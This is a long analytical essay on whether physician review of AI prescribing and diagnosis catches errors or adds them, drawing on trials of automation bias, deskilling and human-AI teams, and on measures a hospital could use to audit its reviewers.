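The last two rows matter most for prescribing because they involve real patients. The Cedars-Sinai cases were virtual urgent care visits for simple complaints, mainly respiratory and urinary. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* points out that the AI wasn't confident enough to give a recommendation in 21 percent of cases, and that the physicians who judged the answers were not blinded. The insulin trial had only 16 patients in each group, but it is still good evidence for a narrow task,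 in which a program adjusts one dose to reach a known blood sugar target.

Agreement with guidelines is also a weak test of prescribing, because an AI system could score perfectly and still recommend naproxen to the woman with the sore knee.

Emanuel and colleagues concede that most of their evidence comes from simulated cases, and that a few recent studies found physicians did as well as AI or better, for instance with atypical cases. They make an exception for radiology, where AI alone hasn't reliably beaten physicians and the two work best together. They also grant that surgery and childbirth still need human hands.

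They treat older models less consistently. According to epocrates, they dismiss a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. That is reasonable for judging how good AI is now. But one of their main examples of physicians making AI worse comes from a study of GPT-4, which is also out of date. How physicians used a general chatbot in 2023 or 2024 is a poor guide to how they would use a better model in a tool built for the task.

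Two of the four also stand to gain if they are right. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, an online clinic that uses AI, and his father Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and in OpenAI. Neal Khosla describes Curai's mission as proving that AI can outperform humans at the core cognitive work of medicine (Southwick, 2026, *Ezekiel Emanuel*). Curai still has a medical team for prescriptions and complicated cases, according to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*. Emanuel, a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, had for years dismissed Vinod Khosla's predictions as nonsense.

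The oncologist Vinay Prasad replies that most *JAMA* essays are by people who profit from what they recommend. His complaint about double standards is fair, but it doesn't make those interests harmless. The AMA has an interest too, since it represents the physicians whose work is at stake.

### Physicians with AI against AI alone

To show that physicians make AI worse, a study has to compare a physician and AI working together against the AI alone. The essay relies heavily on a meta-analysis that did this across many fields. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

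On average, human-AI teams did clearly better than humans alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two, human or AI, was better alone (g = −0.23). When humans alone outperformed the AI, teams did better than both (g = 0.46). When the AI outperformed the humans, teams still did better than the humans but worse than the AI (g = −0.54).

One set of experiments in the analysis shows the pattern well, because it used the same design for different tasks:

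| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. For example, someone who can't recognize a fake review can't tell when the AI has missed one.

If this carries over to medicine, the right comparison depends on what the patient would otherwise get. If a doctor is going to decide anyway, the patient is better off when the doctor uses AI. But a patient who could get the AI's answer directly might be better off without the doctor changing it.

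This finding may not fully apply to current clinical AI. Nearly all the experiments predate medical use of large language models, and many had nothing to do with medicine. Their results also varied enormously. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a human made the final choice after seeing the AI's suggestion, so the analysis provides little evidence about other ways of working together.

Medical Economics reports that Emanuel and colleagues also cite a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that physician-AI teams did not outperform AI alone. Their argument needs stronger evidence, because a team that doesn't outperform the AI may still match it. In that case, the physician adds cost and delay but no errors.

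The best-known medical example is a 2024 trial in which physicians diagnosed written cases. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 76 percent, hardly better than the 74 percent scored by physicians without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, used the same cases and scoring to test whether a better-designed system would help. In their system, also based on GPT-4, the physician and the AI each analyzed the case. The AI then showed where they agreed and disagreed and critiqued each diagnosis.

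This time, physicians scored 82 or 85 percent with the AI, depending on whether they or the AI went first, and 75 percent without it. The AI alone scored 87 percent, which was not significantly different from the teams' scores. With only 70 physicians, the trial could easily have missed a small gap. Still, most of the apparent harm from adding a physician disappeared when the software changed, so involving a physician can't lower scores by a fixed amount.

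Results for treatment decisions are similar. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a 2025 trial in which GPT-4 improved physicians' scores on managing patients but made them slower. Physicians using GPT-4 did not clearly do better than GPT-4 alone. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) notes that many physicians in such studies had never used an advanced AI system, which may have held back the physician-AI teams.

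*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that AI can beat physicians who work without it. OpenAI's o1 and two senior physicians diagnosed 76 real emergency cases from a Boston hospital at three points in each case, using only the text in the record. Two other physicians graded the answers without knowing who had written them. At triage, when the least information was available, o1 found the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 67 percent of cases, against 55 and 50 percent for the physicians. By admission the gap had narrowed, with o1 at 82 percent and the physicians at 79 and 70.

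On five written cases about what to do next for a patient, an early version of o1 scored 89 percent. On the same cases in an earlier study, physicians with GPT-4 scored 41 percent and GPT-4 alone scored 42 percent, so the physicians did about as well as the model they were given. No physician worked with o1 in the study by Brodeur and colleagues, so the results don't show whether one would have improved its answers or made them worse. They call for trials in real care.

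There is also evidence that people and AI can do better together than either does alone. UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick* describes a study that combined physicians' diagnoses for more than 2,000 written cases with those of five language models. Mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only physicians or only models. According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, this is because physicians and models make different mistakes, so when the AI failed, a human often knew the answer. But the researchers merged the answers by formula, so no physician had to decide when to overrule the AI, which is the difficult part of reviewing it.

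### When review adds more errors than it removes

A little arithmetic shows what the claim about errors requires. Suppose an AI system is wrong in a share e of cases. A physician reviews every answer, corrects a share c of the wrong ones, and spoils a share h of the right ones by changing them to something wrong. Then:

errors after review = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × h

Review helps only if it removes more errors than it adds:

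e × c > (1 − e) × h

Suppose a physician corrects half of the AI's errors (c = 50 percent) and spoils one in twenty of its right answers (h = 5 percent). In 1,000 cases, an AI with a 10 percent error rate makes 100 mistakes. The physician corrects 50 of them and spoils 45 of the 900 right answers, which leaves 95 errors, or 9.5 percent. An AI with a 2 percent error rate makes 20 mistakes. The same physician corrects 10 of them and spoils 49 of the 980 right answers, which leaves 59 errors, or 5.9 percent. Review raises the number of errors from 20 to 59 in this case because the more accurate AI leaves the physician fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers to spoil.

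| AI's error rate alone | Error rate after this physician's review | Most right answers a physician who catches half the errors could spoil without doing net harm |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14% | 12.5% |
| 10% | 9.5% | 5.6% |
| 5% | 7.3% | 2.6% |
| 2% | 5.9% | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 5.0% | 0.05% |

For this physician, the break-even point is an AI error rate of about 9 percent.

The last row uses Emanuel's own example from Southwick's interview, an AI that is right 99.9 percent of the time. Emanuel argues that physicians who correct such an AI will mostly introduce errors. The formula supports this only if physicians keep overruling the AI as often as before. A physician who knew how accurate the AI was would presumably overrule it less and so spoil fewer right answers, but might also check less carefully and catch fewer errors. A physician who caught half the errors would have to spoil fewer than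 about one in 2,000 right answers to do any good.

Emanuel and colleagues doubt that physicians can be so restrained. They cite research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to override a program's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. This tendency seems strongest among highly trained experts. Automation bias, the opposite tendency to defer to a program, reduces both the number of errors physicians catch and the number of correct answers they wrongly override.

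Two studies give enough detail to apply the formula to real reviewers. In the Shanghai prescription study by Liu and colleagues, the model raised 15 false alarms on 213 prescriptions, an error rate of 7 percent. The pharmacists corrected ten of these and changed one right answer to a wrong one, so if they changed nothing else, the error rate fell to under 3 percent.

The dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues had the opposite result. Their counts imply that CORA's answer was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions (12.5 percent), while the physicians' final answer was wrong in 128 (17.4 percent). The physicians avoided 31 of CORA's errors but gave a wrong answer in 67 cases where CORA was right. They would have made fewer errors by accepting all of CORA's answers, even though seeing its advice had improved their scores considerably.

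The pharmacists had specific alarms to accept or dismiss, whereas the physicians had already committed to an answer. In most of the 67 cases, the physicians kept their own wrong answer. It is hard to generalize about whether physician review helps or harms, because the result depends on what the reviewer has to do as well as on how good the AI is.

### Severity and hidden facts

The formula counts every error as equally bad. With the AI that errs 2 percent of the time, the physician corrects 10 mistakes and adds 49, so review is still worthwhile if a corrected mistake would have done, on average, more than 4.9 times as much harm as an added one. That is possible, since stopping naproxen in a woman on apixaban may prevent a serious bleed, while choosing acetaminophen over a gel does her little harm even if the gel would have worked better. But a physician can also add dangerous errors, such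 as by halving a correct apixaban dose out of caution. Accuracy scores can't show whether the errors physicians add are more often minor or dangerous.

The formula also assumes a known error rate for the AI. Researchers who use written cases judge the AI's answer against the facts on the page. But advice in a clinic can be right on the recorded facts and still wrong for the patient, perhaps because the patient takes aspirin that nobody recorded.

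Suppose the AI errs in 2 percent of cases on the recorded facts and in another 8 percent because the record is missing something, for a true error rate of 10 percent. The physician who seemed to do harm is now slightly useful again, provided he or she also catches half of the errors caused by missing information. Catching them usually requires talking to the patient, and a physician who reads only the AI's own summary can't catch that many.

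A reader's comment under Prasad's essay uses this point against most of the evidence for AI working alone. In a written case, an expert has already collected and checked the facts, so a physician can add only a second opinion on the reasoning. The experiments may therefore have removed what makes physicians useful. This criticism of the experiments seems right, but it doesn't show that physicians find the missing facts in practice, since a hurried physician may never ask about aspirin.

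The AI could also question the patient. In simulated consultations, AMIE took better histories than physicians did, and software can go through a list of over-the-counter drugs however busy the clinic is. Taking histories from real patients is harder. TecnoAndroid reports that Whyte cites a February 2026 study in which most people failed to communicate effectively with language models and so got little benefit from the models' medical knowledge. Emanuel replies that ChatGPT is less than four years old and that his forecast concerns the next four years.

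Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, whose book the essay criticizes, accepts part of this. In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026), he agrees that AI will eventually learn to build an accurate picture of a patient from a messy real case. The premise that the system lacks the relevant facts will therefore weaken over time, but it should hold longest for facts that require examining the patient, such as whether a swollen knee is full of blood.

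Wachter's disagreement is about everything else physicians do, such as explaining a bad prognosis or helping a patient make the choice that suits them. He compares physicians with doormen, who were expected to disappear when doors became automatic. Luxury buildings still employ doormen because they also take in parcels and listen to complaints. Prasad agrees that patients need human contact but says it needn't come from a specialist. A home visit from a nurse who has a good bedside manner and uses an AI might be better than a trip to a cold clinic. If so, the need for human contact supports keeping a clinician involved, but it doesn't show that a physician should approve each prescription.

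### Better scores and better health

Even if AI beat physicians at diagnosis or treatment choice in a fair comparison, that wouldn't prove that patients do better. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji draws on decades of attempts to improve hospital care. Hospitals often measured processes, such as whether doctors followed a recommended step, because these were easier to measure than patients' health. Some of these measures had little connection with health, and they missed things like trust and communication. Most studies in which AI beats physicians also measure processes. Ranji cites as an example a trial in Kenyan clinics where AI advice improved the recording of diagnoses and treatment plans but didn't reduce treatment failures.

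The cardiologist Eric Topol, quoted by Southwick, similarly objects that the case for AI over doctors "remains unproven" because the studies weren't done in real-world medicine. Stanford Medicine (2026) describes a review of more than 500 medical AI studies, nearly half of which used exam-style questions and only 5 percent of which used real patient data.

Emanuel and colleagues agree that AI needs testing in real care, and they blame the shortage of such tests partly on rules that assume a supervising physician. This explanation has some merit, because if the law requires a physician to approve every case, researchers cannot easily find out how patients would do without one.

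Ranji's objection also applies to physician review. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies published between 2015 and 2025, found that most reported benefits from human-AI teams, but they usually measured short-term task performance and seldom patient outcomes. Anyone who insists on outcome data before removing the physician has little such data to support keeping one. The case for keeping physicians then depends on caution, because the faults of autonomous care are mostly unknown, unlike those of current practice. That is a good reason to move slowly with anticoagulants, but a weaker one when patients would otherwise get no care.

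### Who answers for the decision

The premise about accountability is a moral claim, so no accuracy study can refute it. People want someone to explain a bad outcome and take responsibility for it. Emanuel accepts that people are "more forgiving of death by human than death by machine".

But the premise doesn't establish that a physician must approve each case. A hospital already answers for its laboratory machines without a doctor repeating every blood count, and a clinic or developer could in principle answer for a prescribing system in the same way. Whether the law allows this is a separate question. If physician review raised the error rate from 2 to 5.9 percent, 39 more patients in every 1,000 would get a wrong decision. Some patients might accept that added risk to have a named physician responsible for each decision, but they would have to be told about it.

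### Dividing the work by task

The premises can hold for one decision and fail for another, so the argument is better judged one decision at a time. Both sides come close to saying this. Emanuel and colleagues limit their forecast to certain tasks and exclude radiology. In their August 2026 framework on the role of physicians, the AMA and the Digital Medicine Society accept that individual tasks will change while physicians' responsibilities stay much the same, according to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026). Whyte told Axios that simply performing a diagnostic test is not the practice of medicine, which a defender of autonomous AI could accept while letting AI perform the test.

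Vaccaro and colleagues suggest giving the AI only those parts of a decision at which it is clearly better than people. Just three of the 106 experiments divided the task between people and the AI in advance. On average, the teams in those three did slightly better than either people or the AI alone, but with so few experiments the result could easily be due to chance.

Adjusting insulin towards a target is a prescribing task well suited to AI alone. The program has the readings it needs, the patient and physician have already chosen the target, and frequent small changes matter more than a second opinion. Requiring a physician to approve every change might mainly cause delay. The program would still need limits and a way to hand over a patient who starts having low blood sugar to a physician.

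Choosing a painkiller for the woman with the sore knee is a poor candidate for automation, because the choice depends on an examination and a conversation, and a mistake could put her in the hospital.

Many repeat prescriptions fall between these two. If her kidney tests are recent and nothing has changed, a physician has little to add when renewing her lisinopril. But if she has been ill or has started taking ibuprofen, the same renewal needs a conversation, and the software may lack the information to distinguish these situations.

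## When physician review catches errors and when it does not

Physician approval makes AI advice safer only if the physician can tell good advice from bad. Physicians who follow the advice without checking it, which is called automation bias, let errors through. They can also reject sound advice, which can turn a correct prescription into a wrong one.

Physicians can also rely too much on an AI that raises no alarm. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which a clinician follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a clinician fails to act because the software didn't prompt it. It would be an error of commission to approve naproxen for the woman with the sore knee because the AI suggested it, and an error of omission to renew her lisinopril without checking her potassium because no warning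 appeared.

### Why physicians accept bad advice and reject good advice

A heavy workload pushes physicians towards the quickest response. If approval takes one click and refusal takes a written explanation, a hurried physician will tend to approve. With drug interaction alerts, dismissing the message is quicker than changing the order, and prescribers dismiss most of them. A heavy workload can therefore lead physicians to accept bad advice or reject good advice, depending on which response the software makes quicker.

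An unsure colleague usually hesitates, but a language model can write a wrong answer as smoothly as a right one, so physicians lose a useful warning sign. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, considers it plausible that this fluency worsens automation bias but found no study that tested it directly. Sánchez also describes an experiment in which wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy about as much when they believed it came from a human expert, so the problem isn't unique to machines. Fluency might also lead physicians to reject sound advice after they have caught one confident falsehood, though this too is a guess.

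How hard the advice is to check probably matters more. A radiologist can inspect a spot that software has marked on an image in seconds, but checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that users defer more as an answer becomes harder to verify. A physician who can't check the advice may also fall back on a first impression and reject advice that was right. In the 2024 trial, GPT-4 alone far outscored the physicians who had access to it, and the investigators offered this as one possible explanation but didn't test it.

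### Experiments with deliberate errors

In the best-known early experiment, which Sánchez reviews, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, which was actually fictional. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 percent, so expertise helped but gave far from full protection.

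Taib and colleagues (2026) studied errors of omission in an eye-tracking study that also appears in Sánchez's review. Ten readers from Britain's breast screening service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. When the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 71 percent without the prompts and 39 percent with them. The equivalent in prescribing would be a physician who overlooks a drug interaction that he or she would have noticed without software that appeared to be checking for it.

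The closest test of language models is a randomized trial in Pakistan. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the protocol, and *NEJM AI* published the trial in 2026. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. Half were offered the original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had altered three of the six to include clinically significant errors that were subtle but that a trained doctor should have been able to catch.

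In the preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, physicians given unaltered advice scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and those given advice with planted errors scored 73.3 percent. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the planted errors did not lower scores on the three unaltered cases, physicians lost about 28 points on each altered case. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 percent of participants consulted the model, so the loss was probably larger among those who read the advice.

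These physicians had more than 12 minutes per case and no patients waiting, so time pressure can't be the whole explanation. The trial can't show whether training helps, because every participant had taken the course. It also had no group without AI, so some of the 14 points may reflect the benefit one group got from good advice rather than harm from the bad advice.

Errors were also far more common in these experiments than they should be in practice, affecting 30 percent of the test mammograms in the study by Dratsch and colleagues and half of the cases in Pakistan. When errors are rare, reviewers have more reason to stop checking after a long run of good advice, so they could catch a smaller share of errors in practice even though fewer errors reach patients. Real errors may also be harder to spot, because the record sometimes lacks the fact that would expose them, whereas it contains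 that fact when the error is planted.

### Studies in which physicians relied on AI more selectively

A second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), tried to reduce over-reliance. In it, 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors planted in three. Half also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark test and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. The rating was an average of ratings from three language models of different families. Physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

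This is encouraging, because checking a colored light takes a reviewer almost no time. But other models can probably catch a planted error easily, since the researchers put it into one model's advice by hand. When a mistake isn't planted, models that learn from similar text may all make it, and the light would then be green. The trial also combined two signals, so it can't show which of them helped.

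In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases either without AI or with GPT-4's advice in one of three formats. They left GPT-4's own mistakes in the advice. The table shows how often the radiologists' diagnosis matched the model's top choice, with ranges that cover cases with correct and incorrect explanations.

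| Format of the advice | Matched when the model was right | Matched when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, most likely first | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| A diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped them judge the advice. The table supports this only in part, because radiologists resisted wrong advice about equally well with hardly any explanation. It shows more clearly that a ranked list of five made them much more likely to accept a wrong first choice. Even that comparison is rough, since the model's top choice was wrong in only four to seven of the 20 cases, depending on the format. However, *From model failure to system harm*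 (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites a randomized study of 457 clinicians in which biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 points and image-based explanations gave no significant protection.

When a physician agrees with an AI's wrong answer, the cause may be automation bias, or the two may have made the same mistake independently. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) accounted for this in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, and the AI analyzed every conversation but displayed its suggestions in only some of them. When its suggestion was wrong, the physician's first diagnosis matched it in 56 percent of consultations with the display on and 39 percent with it off. Most of the agreement would therefore have occurred without the display,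 and the remaining difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09). Physicians were also more likely to list the right diagnosis when the display was on (75 percent versus 62 percent). The company that makes the assistant took part in the study.

### Reliance on AI in real care

A large Swedish trial of AI-supported mammography had more reassuring results than the experiments. Sánchez reports that it randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. The AI-supported readers found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual method, and had 44 percent less reading to do. Cancers found between screenings, which include those the readers had missed, were no more common with AI support (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76). The radiologists may have relied on the AI as heavily as the readers in the experiments did, but if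 so, the AI was accurate enough that this did no measurable harm.

Physicians who see the patient themselves have another source of information. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a chatbot interviewed patients at two Chinese hospitals and sent specialists a report with possible diagnoses and tests. The trial included 2,069 patients and 111 specialists, who spent an average of 15 seconds on each report. The specialists' notes on patients with a report were almost statistically indistinguishable from their notes on patients without one, which suggests that they weren't simply copying the chatbot. But the reports explicitly contradicted the specialists' notes in fewer than 6 percent of cases, so the trial provides little evidence of what specialists do when the chatbot is wrong.

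Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe a more direct measure, a review of 1,469 patient visits at 16 primary care clinics in Kenya where clinicians used a language model. Reviewers judged the model's advice actively harmful in 115 visits. Clinicians kept that advice out of the final notes in 48 of those visits (42 percent), but it appeared in the notes for the other 67. In about 118 other visits, an existing risk to the patient disappeared. A later trial of 9,691 patients found no serious harm that investigators attributed to the AI.

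When clinicians miss an error, they can prescribe unnecessary drugs because of it. *Black Box Warning* cites an older study of heart tracings that computers misread as showing atrial fibrillation. Clinicians accepted the false reading in a quarter of cases, and 10 percent of cases led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and anticoagulants.

### Loss of skill after using AI

A reviewer can catch errors only by knowing what the right answer would look like. Deskilling, the loss of skill after a period of relying on automation, would therefore slowly weaken review. Sánchez found only one study that directly measured deskilling in physicians using AI.

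Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopy at four centers in Poland that had introduced software to highlight possible growths in the bowel. They compared procedures that 19 experienced doctors performed without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of the 795 procedures before the introduction and 22.4 percent of the 648 after.

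The study was observational, so the patients may have differed between the two periods. Once the software was available, for instance, doctors might have used it for the patients they thought most likely to have adenomas, leaving lower-risk patients for the unassisted procedures. The decline remained after statistical adjustment for some differences, but adjustment can't remove differences that nobody recorded. A three-month follow-up also can't show whether the decline lasts. The doctors may have become less skilled, or just less attentive when they knew the software was off.

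While the software is in use, its benefit can be larger than this loss. In one randomized trial, similar software raised the detection rate from 40.4 to 54.8 percent. Deskilling therefore matters most when the software fails or isn't available, or when the physician's job is to check it. Nobody knows whether prescribers who approve AI drafts all day become worse at noticing a bad dose.

### The criticism that oversight is symbolic

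Some criticisms of physician review have better support than others. Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that physician review assumes clinicians can reliably correct complex software while caring for patients, though many are already at the limits of their time and attention. The evidence supports their doubts about reliability. Clinicians who stop 42 percent of harmful recommendations provide some protection, but not enough to serve as a failsafe.

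Abulibdeh and colleagues go further and call the protection symbolic. Their summary, reproduced in Pakenham-Walsh's *Who's really in the loop?* (2026), gives three reasons for the failure: AI can spread existing inequities on a large scale, a single supposedly neutral reviewer can't detect harms that fall on people with several disadvantages at once, and clinicians lack the conditions for real scrutiny. Abulibdeh and colleagues add that relying on constant human review may even increase risk in poorer countries, where one clinician may see an enormous number of patients. "Symbolic" seems too strong as a general description, because the Kenyan clinicians kept dozens of harmful recommendations out of the notes, and the Shanghai pharmacists who reviewed a model's alerts dismissed most of the false ones.

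The claim about inequity is harder to answer, because some faults are invisible to anyone who sees one patient at a time. A widely used American program estimated patients' need for extra care from their past medical costs. It underestimated the needs of Black patients because less money had been spent on them than on other patients who were equally ill. A doctor looking at one patient's score could not have seen this pattern. Poor overall accuracy is also invisible in a single case. Sánchez describes a sepsis model that hundreds of American hospitals used before it was independently evaluated. The evaluation found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 percent of its alerts were false.

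Because of such failures, the legal scholar Nicholson Price wants regulators and hospitals to give clinicians a clear and limited role for now, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*. In prescribing, this might mean confirming with patients which medicines they take, instead of having a general duty to make sure the advice is safe. In the longer term, Price wants experts to audit random samples of AI output and developers to test AI with minimal clinician oversight, so that it can work safely where medical expertise is scarce. This resembles the case for autonomous AI, but Price needs to assume only that physicians are unreliable as a safety check, not that AI is better than physicians.

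Abulibdeh and colleagues would keep clinicians involved but change who holds power. They propose treating the AI's output as one contribution to a clinical discussion, giving communities the authority to suspend harmful systems, and making the organizations that design and deploy AI liable for it. Liability might improve everyday review the most, since a hospital that had to pay for missed errors would have a financial reason to give reviewers enough time.

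### Four conditions for effective review

Van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen say effective review requires knowledge of the system, time, authority and a practical ability to intervene. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* explains that they want hospitals to provide for all four from a system's purchase until its retirement, rather than depend on each clinician's vigilance.

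**Knowledge** has to be about the particular system. A prescriber needs to know, say, that the system uses coded diagnoses but not specialists' letters, or that it uses whatever weight is in the record, even if that weight is a year old. The Pakistani trial suggests that a general course on AI isn't enough, and experience may not supply the missing knowledge. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments in which physicians saw treatment results that contradicted an AI's classification of patients but kept trusting the classification. In one of the experiments, the treatment had no effect on any patient, and the physicians failed to notice.

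**Time** promised for review is easily lost. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation*, a study of Reddit discussions about health care, found accounts in which checking AI drafts or a heavier workload used up the time the drafts had saved. Such posts can't show how common this is, but Tao and colleagues measured something similar. Specialists who received the chatbot's reports saw 15 percent more patients per shift than matched colleagues, which helps waiting patients but leaves little of the saved time for checking. Article 26 of the EU's AI Act, as Tambone and colleagues summarize it, requires overseers to have competence, training, authority and support, so it covers time only if "support" includes it.

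**Authority** means that a reviewer can refuse an order without permission from the person who wants it approved. It should also extend beyond the single case, so that a pharmacist who corrects the same wrong dose every day can get someone to fix the rule that produces it.

The **ability to intervene** depends on timing and software. A physician who knows that a dose is wrong and has the authority to stop it may still be unable to, because the pharmacy has already dispensed the drug or because the software offers only an "approve" button.

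These conditions come from reasoning about what review requires, and no trial has tested them together. Sebin and Karaman Sebin found only limited evidence that governance of any kind reduces harm to patients. A hospital that adopts the conditions should therefore measure whether its reviewers catch errors.

### What a hospital could measure

**Review time** is the simplest measure, since the software can record when a physician opens and approves each order. A median of three seconds for patients on ten medicines would be strong evidence that physicians aren't reading the orders. But a longer time may only mean that the physician was interrupted, and a short one can reflect a well-designed screen. With the model's help, pharmacists in the Shanghai study halved their average review time and caught far more errors.

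**Override rate** is the share of recommendations that the reviewer rejects or changes. Sánchez proposes it as an exploratory measure and warns that a rate near zero can mean either blind acceptance or an accurate AI. Even a moderate rate can hide opposite behavior. Suppose two physicians each review 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong:

| | Physician A | Physician B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 45 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
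| Right recommendations overridden | 5 of 950 | 45 of 950 |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |

Physician A is an excellent reviewer, while physician B does more harm than good if B's decisions are worse than the AI recommendations they replace. To tell them apart, the hospital needs someone else to judge a sample of each physician's decisions, including the recommendations they accepted. Written reasons help if they refer to the patient and not just to the AI's advice.

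**Catch rate on planted errors** comes closest to what the hospital wants to know. The hospital could add invented cases with known mistakes to the review queue, block them from reaching the pharmacy, and count how many the physician stops. A physician who catches 8 of 10 could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 44 to 97 percent, so judging individuals takes many more cases. Reviewers who know that tests are coming may check harder than usual. The hospital will also tend to plant errors that are visible in the record, such as naproxen with apixaban, so a good score is weak evidence that physicians would catch errors that only a conversation would reveal.

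A catch rate also rewards a physician who rejects everything, so the hospital should plant some recommendations that look wrong but are right. One example is the 5 mg apixaban dose for the woman with the sore knee. A cautious physician may be tempted to halve it, but it is correct because her creatinine of 1.4 mg/dL is just below the cut-off of 1.5.

To measure reviewers' ability to intervene, the hospital could track how long it takes to stop an order after someone objects, and how many rejected orders still reach the patient. These figures don't include objections that reviewers never raised. To watch for deskilling, the hospital could have physicians handle a sample of cases without AI at regular intervals, as Sánchez suggests. Each round should be similarly difficult, since a lower score might otherwise reflect harder cases rather than lost skill. The hospital could also run the AI on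 the same cases without showing physicians its output, as Cusacovich and colleagues did, to identify the mistakes that both make, which physician review is least likely to catch.

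## Consulting a clinician during the decision or reviewing it afterwards

Embedded consultation involves a clinician while they can still change the outcome. Post-hoc review happens too late for that, even if the reviewer has the knowledge, time and authority to stop a bad prescription.

How late a clinician can review a decision depends on how quickly harm could follow. A pharmacist who checks a 90-day renewal of lisinopril the next morning has missed the first tablet but can still stop the other 89. A review after a single injection is too late to stop any of the dose.

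A decision can also become hard to change before anyone has acted on it. Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult that checks clinicians' notes for errors. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) report in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that the designers first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. Testing showed that this was too late, because the clinician had often already explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back.

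### Who drafts and who checks

Systems also differ in whether the AI drafts and a clinician checks, or a clinician drafts and software checks. Combining this with timing gives four arrangements, all in use or being tested.

| | Check comes before the decision takes effect | Check comes afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| **AI drafts, clinician checks** | Stillson's online urgent care service; Google's g-AMIE, which drafts a plan for a physician to approve | Sampled review of an AI coach's conversations at Grow Therapy; later phases of Utah's renewal program |
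| **Clinician drafts, software checks** | Drug interaction alerts; AI Consult | Retrospective drug utilization review in Medicaid, the American public insurance program for people with low incomes |

Clinicians' inattention does more damage when the AI writes the drafts than when it checks theirs. If a physician approves the AI's drafts without reading them, its errors reach patients, whereas if a clinician ignores checking software, patients get the care they would have received without it. Checking software can still make care worse, because it may lead a clinician to abandon a good plan, or to draft less carefully in the belief that the software will catch mistakes.

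However, if the clinician writes every draft, the software saves them little work. Software that only checks those drafts can improve care for patients who already have a clinician, but it can't do much for people without one. Advocates of autonomous AI care most about those people, so they have good reason to prefer that the AI write the drafts.

### Pharmacists on rounds and letters in the mail

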